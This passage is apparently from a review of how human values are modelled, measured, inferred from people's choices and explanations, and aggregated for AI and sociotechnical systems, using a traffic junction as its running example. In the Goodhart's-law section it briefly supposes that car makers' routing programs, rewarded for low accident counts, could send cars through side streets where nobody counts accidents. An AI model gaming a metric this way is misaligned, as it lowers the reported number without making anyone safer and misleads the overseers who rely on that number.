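Sierra and colleagues used four such readings to compare three tax rules for the game: no tax, a tax that rises with the winnings of each round, and a flat tax of one third. When the player always cooperated and the opponent chose at random, the rising tax came out best under the strict reading and worst under the reading that counts only the player's own gain. That second reading is equality in name only, but people do use the names of values this way. The preference belongs to a particular $\alpha$, so any judgement of alignment based on it does too. Anyone can compute how well the traffic does by one resident's reading of safety, but her neighbour's reading may give a different answer.

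### One value, several readings

A system with many users needs to represent different interpretations of the same value. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) proposes a "value taxonomy", a branching diagram that starts with abstract ideas, moves to more specific ones and ends in properties that a computer can check. Formally, it is a triple $(N, E, I)$, where the nodes $N$ are the ideas and properties, the links $E$ run from the general to the specific, and $I$ assigns importance to nodes, for example from −1 (opposed) to 1 (of the utmost importance). An idea can fall under more than one other idea, as equal treatment falls under both social justice and equality. An idea's importance must be an average of the importance of the nodes directly below it, so nobody can rate safety as vital while giving every concrete aspect of it a low weight.

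Osman and d'Inverno's main example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks among people one knows. A group of single parents took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to stop members from always asking for help and never offering it. This definition didn't suit a group of volunteers who support older people, since the older people are supposed to ask for help without giving any back. For this group, fairness meant spreading the work evenly among the volunteers. The taxonomy keeps both meanings as branches, and each context has its own weights. In their illustration, the group supporting older people gives the even spread of work a weight of 0.9 and the give-and-take properties a weight of zero. A city could also weight safety by context, giving minor accidents more weight outside a school than on the ring road.

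To score a community, Osman and d'Inverno multiply the satisfaction of each property by its importance, add up the results and divide by the number of properties. Suppose a community satisfies give and take to degree 0.5 and the even spread of work to degree 0.9, with weights of 1 and 0.5. Its alignment with fairness is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{2} = 0.475.$$

This score is hard to interpret because the formula divides by the number of properties, not their total weight. A community with these weights that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75. The taxonomy also has a third property with a weight of zero, and counting it in the denominator would lower the calculated score to 0.32 even though nobody in the community cares about it. Osman and d'Inverno present the formula as one simple option among many, and dividing by the total weight would fix both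 problems. With the current formula, communities with different weights should not compare their scores.

They also expect stakeholders to agree on the abstract ideas and engineers to define the properties. Everyone at the junction agrees that safety matters, but not on what to count, so this arrangement would let the engineers decide which rule is safer.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects to the whole approach. It argues that utility functions and preference relations model values poorly, and it wants to keep systems from "collapsing the diversity of human values into oversimplified metrics". It does not recommend free text either, because a written statement of values need not commit to any view of what values are or how they are structured. A taxonomy meets part of the objection, because people can see the different interpretations of a value and argue about them. But the calculation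 still produces a single number, and a user who receives only the 0.475 cannot tell whether give and take or the division of work is the weak point.

### Whether the number measures safety

Deciding whether to count only serious accidents or all accidents is an ordinary problem in the social sciences, which often study things nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply social scientists' measurement tools to computing. They distinguish a construct, such as safety or fairness, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces numbers for it. A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct, and establishing this takes argument as well as data.

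A measure should also be reliable, meaning it gives similar results as long as the construct hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The junction figures are also unreliable. If the two rules were equally dangerous and accidents happened independently, chance alone would split ten serious accidents at least as unevenly as 4 to 6 about three times in four, and fifty accidents at least as unevenly as 20 to 30 about one time in five. A single year's figures are therefore weak evidence for either rule, even among people who agree on the indicator.

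Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, each of which raises a question about the accident counts.

| Aspect | Question at the junction |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the junction? |
| Content validity | Does the count cover everything that safety means here, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures, such as hospital records? |
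| Discriminant validity | Does it partly track something else, such as how many people use the junction? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not in the formula, such as insurance claims? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe, for instance that slower traffic is safer? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people act on the score? |

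Face validity, the most basic of these tests, reveals an error in Osman and d'Inverno's model. The model describes balanced give and take as people not asking for more help than they offer. But the printed formula requires the ratio of requests to offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with that ratio. If the highest possible ratio is 10, someone who asks for help ten times and offers it once gets the top score of 1, while someone who offers ten times and asks once gets −0.9. This is surely a slip, but it also appears in the conference version, *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024). A program that used the printed formula would reward the greedy members whom the single parents wanted to restrain.

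Failures of discriminant validity are harder to see. Some American health programmes offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and the models that select these patients often use the cost of care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, a difference that Jacobs and Wallach trace to structural racism and unequal access to care. Cost therefore reflected access as well as need, and only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. An accident count can go wrong in a similar way. If a junction is so frightening that parents stop letting their children cross it, few children will be hurt there and the count will make it look safe.

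The same questions apply to any software that produces the indicators. If the city used a language model to sort accident reports into serious and minor, that model would also be a measuring instrument. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges.

Some disagreements about how to measure a value are disagreements about what the value means. Jacobs and Wallach's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that Black and white defendants rated high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both calculations were correct, and later papers proved that no such system can meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude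 that the two sides held different views of what fairness is, and that putting the dispute in mathematical terms hid it from the people most affected.

Residents could disagree about the junction in either way. One may want to count minor accidents because she believes they give early warning of serious ones, a belief that data can confirm or refute. Another may hold that a scraped bumper has nothing to do with safety, a view that accident statistics cannot refute.

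Jacobs and Wallach also criticise the maker of COMPAS for calling its method "objective", because measurement always involves assumptions and so is "never objective". This contradicts the objective stance only if "objective" means free of judgement. The online-institutions approach puts the judgement into the stakeholders' agreement, where people can inspect it. But a score is easier to pass on than the agreement behind it, and a city that announced an "objective safety score of 0.5" would invite the misunderstanding that Jacobs and Wallach describe.

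### When the indicator becomes a target

A measure can stop being valid once people start to act on it. Many American school districts used changes in pupils' test scores to measure how effective teachers were, and then based decisions about money and jobs on the results. According to Jacobs and Wallach, schools responded by manipulating their scores, and teachers taught to the test. The scores became a worse measure of good teaching once schools and teachers had a reason to raise them by other means. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

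If the city rewards makers of self-driving cars for a low number of accidents at the junction, the makers could improve the brakes. They could also send their cars through side streets where nobody counts accidents, or pay for scratches privately so that the city never receives a report. If only serious accidents count, they could dispute which ones are serious. All of these lower the number, but only better brakes make anyone safer. This is Russell's problem of the missing variables again, except that many participants are optimising. Some of them are programs, which may route cars through the side streets even if nobody at the company intended it.

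Jacobs and Wallach advise against using a measure where doing so would compromise values one wants to uphold. The city could keep the accident count for comparing rules and attach no reward to it. It could also check the count against hospital admissions, which car makers can't easily influence. If reported accidents fall but admissions do not, the count has stopped measuring safety. Aspiration levels help a little, since nobody gains by manipulating a score comfortably above the threshold, but they strengthen the temptation to manipulate a score just below it.

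### Values that concern how a result came about

A state can include the total number of accidents. Honesty and consent are harder to capture in a state because they concern conduct. Suppose the city holds location data from 10,000 drivers, with each driver's agreement on file. It may have asked them before collecting the data, or collected the data in secret for a month and asked afterwards. If the files are undated, the final database is the same in both cases. Anyone who cares about consent prefers the first history, but a function of the final state must give both the same score.

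The unused assumption that values justify actions matters here. Several of the psychologists' definitions that Osman and d'Inverno collect say that values concern ways of acting as well as end states. Osman and d'Inverno therefore allow properties to attach to actions, and give "lying is never acceptable" as an example, although their worked examples all concern results. The 2023 paper acknowledges that some of its design rules together amount to a weak form of consequentialism, the view that acts matter because of their outcomes. Sierra and colleagues adopt a consequentialist view from the start. Their model could still account for actions, because each transition consists of a starting state, an action and a resulting state. Their preference function ignores the action, but a function $\mathrm{Prf}(s, a, s')$ could distinguish asking from taking.

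A more general repair adds the history to the state. In place of $s_t$, the system keeps

$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_t, h_t), \qquad h_t = (a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $h_t$ lists all actions so far. Any value that depends on recorded acts is now a function of the state, and the stance holds again. The trick is less artificial than it looks, since the yearly accident total is already a piece of history. Online institutions are also well placed to use it, because every action passes through their interface.

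However, including history in the state greatly increases the number of possible states. With ten possible actions at each step, twenty steps allow $10^{20}$ different histories, so a real system has to keep summaries, such as a mark that consent came before collection. Designers must know in advance which summaries will matter. Including history also weakens the stance, because once the state may contain everything that anyone has done, almost any judgement about recorded conduct counts as a function of the state. The main remaining requirement is that the relevant facts be observable.

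Honesty does not meet that demand, because it depends on what people believe, and the system is assumed to have no access to its participants' beliefs. A driver who reports a blocked road when the road is clear may be lying or mistaken. Consent meets the demand in part. A log can record that a driver pressed "agree" before the city collected anything, but not whether she understood the question or was free to refuse. Adding history therefore helps mainly with values that depend on the order of events rather than on what people thought.

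Even with a perfect record of lies, we would still have to decide how to score it. If each lie lowers the score, a traffic officer can improve the score by telling one lie that prevents five. Someone who thinks lying is never acceptable will object to that lie. Making "someone has lied" a critical state does not solve this, because every state after the first lie is then unacceptable and the function can no longer distinguish between them. A rule that forbids each participant to lie is closer to what this person means.

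### Checkable rules in place of scores

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) turns values into rules without scoring them. The rules are written in SLEEC, a language named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. They use "when" for the triggering event, "then" for the system's required response, "within" for a deadline and "unless" for exceptions.

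One example is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and adjusts to changes in her health and her consent. The value of autonomy leads to a goal, "Vital Signs Consent", which uses consent as an observable proxy for autonomy. The goal leads to tasks such as explaining the purpose of the monitoring and obtaining agreement. A program then translates the goals and tasks into rules, and a checker looks for conflicts before anyone builds the system. The checker finds rules that can never apply without breaking another rule, and rules that conflict only in certain situations.

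One such clash arose when a patient switched to partial monitoring while the system was tracking her outdoors. One rule required outdoor tracking to stop, and another required outdoor tracking, once started, to go ahead within 300 seconds. The checker reported the two rules by name, whereas a satisfaction score could have hidden the clash by offsetting a loss of privacy with a gain in monitoring.

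Two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer of the sensor system then met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the physical sensors would compromise the system. The group agreed to anonymise the data and change how the network transmits them, and it dropped the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change of consent. The sensors may therefore keep collecting data after a patient withdraws her consent to outdoor tracking. Whether anonymous collection against her wishes still respects her autonomy is a question of content validity, and no patient attended the meeting. The trial shows that the method can reveal a conflict, but a single session with three specialists provides little evidence about how well it resolves one.

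Rules suit values like consent because they can prescribe an order of events, and designers can check them for conflicts without predicting what participants will do. But these checks don't measure how well a rule serves a value, so both junction rules could pass every check even if one led to more injuries than the other. Passing also doesn't show that the rules express the value. For instance, the formal version of the consent goal limits monitoring to authorised sensors, but only while the patient's consent status is "full", so another rule has to protect a patient who has given partial consent. A city would probably want both methods, using rules to require that drivers be asked before their data is collected, and scores to measure accidents at the junction.

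## Estimating what people value from what they say and choose

In the junction example, the city decided what to count as safety and how much weight to give it. Designers can also try to learn these things from the people a system affects. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023), Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues call this task value inference and divide it into identifying the values that matter in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining those rankings into one for the group.

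Questionnaires tend to produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that don't match what people do. People's rankings of their values also change with the situation. For example, someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore recommend estimating values from what people do together with the reasons they give for it.

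The three steps leave out how a person interprets each value, meaning what they count as serving it. City planners learn little from the weight a driver gives to comfort until they know whether she means smooth roads or few traffic lights. A full estimate of her value system must include both her interpretations and her weights.

### Finding the values that matter in one context

General lists such as Schwartz's are a poor guide to a particular decision, because not every value on them is relevant to it. Axies, a method that Liscio and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds a list for one context from opinions that people have written about it. Several annotators first work alone. Software shows each annotator one opinion at a time, choosing the next to differ as much as possible from those already shown, so they see the whole range of views without reading thousands of similar texts. When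 an opinion seems to express a new value, the annotator adds it to a personal list. The annotators then merge their lists, and the software flags values that seem similar.

In Axies, people interpret texts that software finds for them. But *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* acknowledges that a small group of experts decides which values to list, while stakeholders contribute only texts they have already written. If the annotators misread a concern and leave a value off the list, no later step can recover it, because nobody can estimate a weight for an unlisted value.

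### The energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân

In April and May 2020, the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its citizens what mattered to them in future energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options and could explain in writing why they supported an option. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 explanations, in which four annotators found 18 values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) tests ways of estimating each participant's ranking of the five most frequent values.

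They first linked a value to an option if at least 20 explanations across all participants mentioned the value in support of that option. The table shows these links for an invented participant who gives 60 points to local initiative.

| Option | Her points | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The municipality takes the lead | 0 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
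| Inhabitants do it themselves | 60 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The market decides | 20 | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Large-scale generation in a few places | 20 | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Energy storage | 0 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Become a major energy supplier | 0 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| **Score from choices alone** | | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| **Score after her explanation** | | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The simplest choice-based method scores each value by adding up the points a participant gave to the options linked to it. It ranks self-determination last for a woman who wants inhabitants to run things themselves. It is also biased toward cost-effectiveness, which is linked to every option and so always scores 100, leaving no way for any participant to rank another value above it.

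A second method counts how often a participant's explanations mention each value, without using the points. A third keeps the choice-based ranking and uses the explanations only to break ties.

The two remaining methods let explanations override choices. Suppose the participant mentions only self-determination when explaining the 60 points she gave an option, but her choice-based ranking puts four other values above it. One method resolves this conflict by deleting the links between those four values and that option, which moves self-determination from last place to first. The other method compares explanations for different options. If a participant supports one option because of leadership and another because of self-determination, it deletes the link between each option and the value she mentioned only for the other.

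Liscio and colleagues judged the estimates by how well they agreed with those of human evaluators. Resolving conflicts between participants' choices and explanations improved this agreement. The methods' estimates therefore came closer to an outside reader's, which is useful, but a participant might disagree with both.

The team also tested a way to choose which participants to ask for clarification. A language-processing program labels the values in participants' explanations, and the system then asks those whose choice-based and text-based rankings differ most whether it has understood them. This worked about as well as standard ways of picking texts for people to label. The team used existing annotations in place of participants' replies, so the test does not show how people would react to such a question.

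### Learning interpretations and weights separately

In the consultation, the links between options and values came from counting mentions across all participants. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn the interpretation of each value first, and then each person's weights. If $A_i(e)$ is the score of option $e$ under value $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives that value, her total for the option is

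$$U(e) = \sum_i w_i A_i(e).$$

The satisfaction functions $A_i$ express the interpretations. An option can be a sequence of actions, such as a drive across town. Its score under each value is then the sum of the scores of its steps.

In an example by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, a drive through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the centre totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4. She takes the highway, although the centre scores better on efficiency, the value she cares about most. If the weights add up to 1, her choice shows only that her weight for efficiency is below 8/11 (about 0.73). Her choices between routes with other trade-offs would narrow the range.

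The method makes the strong assumption that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone interprets them in roughly the same way. It also assumes that people choose the option that scores best according to the weight they give each value, and that anything else, such as a habit or a passing need, matters only when two options tie.

To learn an interpretation, the program needs comparisons that concern one value at a time. An expert looks at two options and says how much better one of them serves, say, sustainability, as a number $y$ between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means equally well. A neural network proposes scores, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these into a predicted answer:

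$$p(e, e') = \frac{\exp A_i(e)}{\exp A_i(e) + \exp A_i(e')}.$$

Training adjusts the network until $p$ is close to $y$ across the comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the fit is perfect and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by a constant added to every score, which doesn't change the options' ranking.

The program then learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. It starts with trial weights, calculates how often someone with those weights would take each action in each situation, and compares the result with how often the real person does. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats the calculation and comparison.

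Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulations. In the first, firefighters choose among five actions in 400 possible situations and weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). From 10,000 comparisons per value, the program learned scores that ordered about 99% of new pairs correctly. It also recovered the weights almost exactly, estimating 0.201 and 0.800 for a firefighter whose true weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

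These were very favourable conditions. The simulated firefighters were built to follow the model, and the "expert" comparisons were calculated exactly from the true scores. The program also received each firefighter's complete decision rule, whereas in practice it would have only a sample of behaviour.

The second simulation uses 714 road segments from Shanghai, and its drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced every driver's routes, apart from ties, but still got some weights wrong. For a driver whose true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, it estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so a driver in a hurry and a driver who cares about the climate often take the same road, and the program cannot distinguish them by their routes.

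### Different values behind the same choices

More route data from the same network would not have corrected those weights. The problem gets worse when the interpretations are also unknown, as two invented drivers show. Ana and Ben both talk about speed and quiet. To Ana, speed means few minutes and quiet means passing few homes, with ten homes counting as much as one minute. She gives the two values equal weight. Ben gives speed all the weight and doesn't care about the residents. To him, a fast route is short and free of hassle, and ten homes bother him as much as an extra minute because he has to brake in residential streets.

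| Route | Minutes | Homes passed | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 30 | 0 | −15 | −30 |
| Short cut | 24 | 100 | −17 | −34 |
| Back road | 27 | 20 | −14.5 | −29 |

Ana and Ben both prefer the back road, then the ring road, then the short cut. Ben's total is twice Ana's on any route anyone could build, so they will always make the same choices. But if the city puts up noise barriers along the short cut, it becomes better by Ana's values but not by Ben's. If the city assumed that Ben shared Ana's values, it would wrongly count him among the people who want the barriers.

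The general reason is that choices depend only on the total. Write the weights as a vector $\mathbf w$ and the scores as a vector $\mathbf A(e)$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf A(e) = \left(\mathbf w^{\top}M^{-1}\right)\left(M\mathbf A(e)\right),$$

so changed interpretations $M\mathbf A$ with suitably changed weights predict the same choices. Ben comes from Ana by $M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$, which turns her weights (½, ½) into (½, 0). He then rescales them to (1, 0). Requiring that no weight be negative rules out some matrices, but plenty remain. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even unlimited data of this kind would fit more than one answer.

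Asking the two drivers which route is better for speed alone gives a different kind of data, which can distinguish them. Ana says the short cut (24 minutes against 30 for the ring road), while Ben says the ring road (30 minutes against 34 for the short cut). This is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues collect comparisons for each value separately.

Knowing which option is better under each value is still not enough, because we also need to know how far apart the scores are. Suppose options *a* and *b* score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two values, and *c* lies between them on both. If *c* scores (0.3, 0.3), weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit someone who likes *a* best and *c* least. If *c* scores (0.3, 0.7), no weights fit that ranking, although the order of the options under each value hasn't changed. Graded answers solve this in theory, but people would probably rate each option on a scale of, say, 1 to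 5, and the formula would then treat a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5.

When the interpretations of the values are known, it also helps to observe choices in which the values conflict, such as between a fast road and a slower one that saves fuel. Researchers can invent such choices in a survey if the real road network has none.

The remaining aid is to assume that everyone interprets the values in the same way. That makes weights comparable between people, but it settles the case of Ana and Ben by assumption. If most drivers take speed to mean minutes, the program will report that Ben gives half his weight to quiet. Osman and d'Inverno's two groups meant different things by fairness, which suggests that such cases are common enough to matter. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the assumption may fail, especially in multicultural societies, but expect it to hold better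 in fields such as medicine.

### Value systems for groups of people

A system with thousands of users could estimate a separate value system for each user, which would take a lot of data, or a single one for everyone, which might fit nobody. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) instead look for a few groups whose members give the values the same weights, while the whole society shares one interpretation of each value.

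Their program starts with provisional groups and repeats two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict her choices, then adjusts the weights and interpretations to fit the new groups better. It gives priority to the interpretations by raising a penalty whenever they match the value-by-value comparisons less well than the best match so far. It occasionally adds or removes a group at random, because the two steps can get stuck on a mediocre solution.

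The team rates a solution on three measures. Coherence is the share of comparisons about single values that the learned interpretations get right. Representativeness is the share of people's choices that their group's weights predict, and conciseness is how often the two most similar groups disagree.

The data came from a Swiss survey in which 388 travellers each chose nine times between two train connections. The connections differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains, and the team assumed that travellers cared about time, cost and comfort. One set of weights for all travellers predicted 80.7% of choices, while separate weights for three groups predicted 84.5%. The two most similar groups disagreed on about 43% of the comparisons.

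| Main value (weight) | Travellers | Choices predicted | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (0.92) | about 262 | 86.5% | Few business trips |
| Time (0.70) | about 88 | 79.7% | 23% on business, against 9% overall |
| Cost (0.89) | about 38 | 81.6% | 16% shopping, against 8% overall |

Business travellers were concentrated in the group that values time, which is encouraging because the program had no data on the purpose of anyone's trip. The choice of three groups was partly a judgement, since two groups scored best on the team's own index.

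The interpretations in this study deserve more suspicion. Coherence was perfect, but nobody had asked the travellers what they meant by comfort. The researchers wrote the comparisons, and counted a connection as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where these two features conflicted, they let the program determine which connection was more comfortable. Comfort then received 99% of the weight in the single-group solution, and the researchers suspect that the program resolved those cases to fit the travellers' choices. If so, "comfort" partly reflected whatever the travellers chose, much as Ben's "speed" absorbed his dislike of residential streets.

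A network that predicted choices without considering values got 96.4% right. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude from its higher accuracy that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values, though a network with roughly 2,700 adjustable numbers may also have memorised some of the 3,492 choices. When the program fixed the interpretations first and then fitted one set of weights, instead of learning both together, it predicted only 75.0% of choices correctly. The example with options *a*, *b* and *c* explains why, since interpretations that fit every comparison can still leave no weights that fit the choices.

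*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Its program also learns how to act on each group's behalf. During training, people compare pairs of the program's attempts and say which is better, both overall and under each value. Collecting these comparisons during training matters because scores learned from a fixed set of examples can be badly wrong about situations outside that set.

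The people in the tests were again simulated. There were 15 firefighters, with five different sets of weights among them, and 28 car users, with 14 sets among them, who care about safety, comfort and reaching their destination. The table compares the new program with the 2025 method, which asks no questions during practice, and with an earlier program that asks questions but does not look for groups.

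| Choices predicted | 2025 method | Earlier program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 91.5% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Car users | 77.1% | 89.0% | 90.8% |

The 2025 method scored 91.5% for firefighters when predicting choices between given examples, but a program that acted on its learned scores behaved incompetently. So a learned value system can predict such choices well and still be unsafe for an artificial agent to act on.

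The new program found four or five groups of firefighters. It found only four to six groups of car users, merging many of the 14 sets of weights. Its interpretation of comfort matched just 74.8% of the car users' comparisons. In some runs, it learned two value systems that ranked the examples differently but produced the same behaviour, so observing behaviour alone could not distinguish those groups.

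### Habit, error and missing options

All these methods treat a choice as evidence of what someone values. But a driver may take the ring road out of habit, or because she wrongly believes that the short cut is closed. Liscio and colleagues cite a result by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) that nobody can infer a person's preferences and her degree of rationality from behaviour alone. A driver who always picks the best route by her values acts exactly like a driver with the opposite values who always picks the worst route by hers. We dismiss the second explanation because we already assume that people are roughly competent, and we could not justify that assumption from any record of their routes.

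The error in the simulations is easy to handle because the simulated people occasionally act at random, and random errors tend to cancel out over many observations. A habit biases choices in the same direction every morning, so more data only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong weights.

Choices can also mislead when people lack options. If only one street leads to the hospital, driving down it is compatible with any weights. Lack of money can have a similar effect. The Swiss travellers in the cost group had incomes about 9% below average and less access to a car, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say explains their concern with price. It does, but these travellers may be choosing cheaper trips because they have to, rather than because they value cost efficiency. A railway that used this estimate to offer them cheaper, slower trains might serve their budgets better than their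 values.

Liscio and colleagues reply that stated reasons can correct for much of this. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something includes treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a choice came from such deliberation, the values behind it should appear in the person's explanation. When a traveller writes "I'd take the fast train if I could afford it", the railway learns that she would prefer the fast train, which it could not learn from her ticket purchases. Someone who chose out of habit may say so, or may be unable to give a reason.

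This is a good argument for asking people to explain their choices, but a weaker one for always letting the explanation override the choice. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgements come mostly from quick intuitions. If so, people may make up their explanations afterwards. Liscio and colleagues set this aside because they study valuing as deliberation. People may also misreport their reasons if they expect their answers to influence policy. In the consultation, 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no explanation, so their choices could not be corrected this way.

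The rule for resolving conflicts also takes a participant's not mentioning a value as evidence that it didn't motivate her choice. When the invented participant explained her 60 points by self-determination alone, the rule removed the link between cost-effectiveness and that option, though she may have thought the cost too obvious to mention.

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* describes a hypothetical software agent that questions a woman called Amber, whose estimated values differ noticeably from those of her society. The agent tries to find out whether its list of values lacks one she holds, whether it has misread her behaviour, or whether she disputes that she differs from the others. It also helps her reflect, since people are often unaware of their own priorities until they have to choose in a concrete case. But reflection can change priorities as well as reveal them, so an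 estimate made after the conversation may partly describe values that Amber formed while talking to the agent.

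## Combining several values and several people

A city may have estimated the value systems of thousands of residents and drivers who share one road network. To compare two rules for that network, the city has to combine scores across the values that matter and across the people who hold them. Researchers call each of these steps an aggregation.

### Why the order can matter

Suppose the city considers using cameras instead of traffic officers at its junction. It asks two residents how the change would affect security and privacy, on a scale from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better). Person A thinks cameras catch more offenders but record everyone who passes, so she answers 1 for security and −1 for privacy. Person B thinks an officer can step in where a camera can't, but he would rather be filmed than stopped and questioned, so he answers −1 for security and 1 for privacy.

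The city wants to be cautious about values, so it judges a change by its worst effect. It also wants to treat people equally, so it averages over them. If it takes each person's minimum first, both residents come out at −1, and so does the average. If it averages over people first, security and privacy both come out at 0, and so does the minimum. The order of the steps therefore determines whether the cameras are rated as bad as possible or harmless, even though the residents' answers are the same. Averaging first protects only the city's average on each value, because the two objections cancel out before the minimum is taken. Taking minimums first protects each person against a bad effect.

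Sierra and colleagues set out both routes and note that the group's preference will in general depend on which one it takes. The arithmetic mean avoids the problem. With $n$ people, $m$ values and $s_{iv}$ as person $i$'s score on value $v$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}s_{iv}\right)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}s_{iv}\right),$$

because both sides add up the same $nm$ numbers and divide by $nm$. Taking the minimum both times is also safe. But using one rule twice isn't always enough, as majority voting shows. Suppose one resident thinks a rule serves security and privacy but not speed, another thinks it serves security and speed but not privacy, and a third thinks it serves none of them. Two residents out of three find that the rule serves most of the values. Yet only security has a majority of residents behind it, so a vote on each value rejects the rule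 two to one.

Using the mean assumes that a point of privacy is worth a point of security, and that a point for A is worth a point for B. Gains also offset losses, so cameras that divide the town get the same score as a change nobody notices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that any such combination depends on the units. If the city switches from minutes to seconds without changing the weights, delay counts sixty times as much.

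Less obviously, the equation holds only if everyone gives the values the same weights. Suppose A gives security a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1, and B does the reverse. A's total for the cameras is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and B's is also 0.8, so both are strongly in favour. If the city instead averages their scores (0 on each value) and their weights (0.5 on each), the cameras get 0. Better street lighting, which both residents score at 0.1 on each value, gets 0.1 from this combined value system and beats the cameras, although both residents prefer the cameras.

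### The consensus closest to everyone

The first method designed to combine whole value systems does average, or nearly average, scores and weights separately. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, look for the consensus that lies closest to all the individual value systems. They measure closeness with

$$U_p=\left[\sum_{i} w_i\sum_{j}\left|T_i[j]-T_S[j]\right|^p\right]^{1/p}.$$

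Here $T_i[j]$ is one of the numbers in person $i$'s value system, such as her score for an option under a value, and $T_S[j]$ is the corresponding number in the consensus. The person's influence is $w_i$, and the parameter $p$, which is at least 1, controls how heavily large disagreements count. A program finds the $T_S$ that minimizes $U_p$, once for people's interpretations of the values and once for their priorities among them.

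Suppose three people with equal influence give safety weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

| $p$ | Consensus weight | Sum of distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 (the median) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 (the mean) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ∞ | 0.5 (the midpoint of the extremes) | 1.1 | 0.4 |

As $p$ grows, the consensus moves towards the outlier. The sum of distances goes up and the largest distance goes down.

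*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 795 value systems estimated from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Each participant's interpretation was a table of ones and zeros showing which of the five values they considered relevant to each of the six options. At $p=2$, each entry in the consensus table is the share of participants who made that link. The highest is 0.452, for leadership as a reason to let the municipality take charge. At $p=1$, each entry is the median, which is always 0 because no link was made by half the participants or more. At $p=\infty$, every entry is 0.5 because at least one participant made each link and at least one did not.

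Both extremes are useless for choosing a policy. If all entries in the table are equal, all six options get the same score, whatever the weights. At $p=\infty$, all five values also tie in the consensus ranking. At $p=2$, cost-effectiveness comes first and nature and landscape second, with the others tied behind them. Going from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ halves the largest distance in the table, from 1 to 0.5, but raises the average distance from about 0.09 to 0.5.

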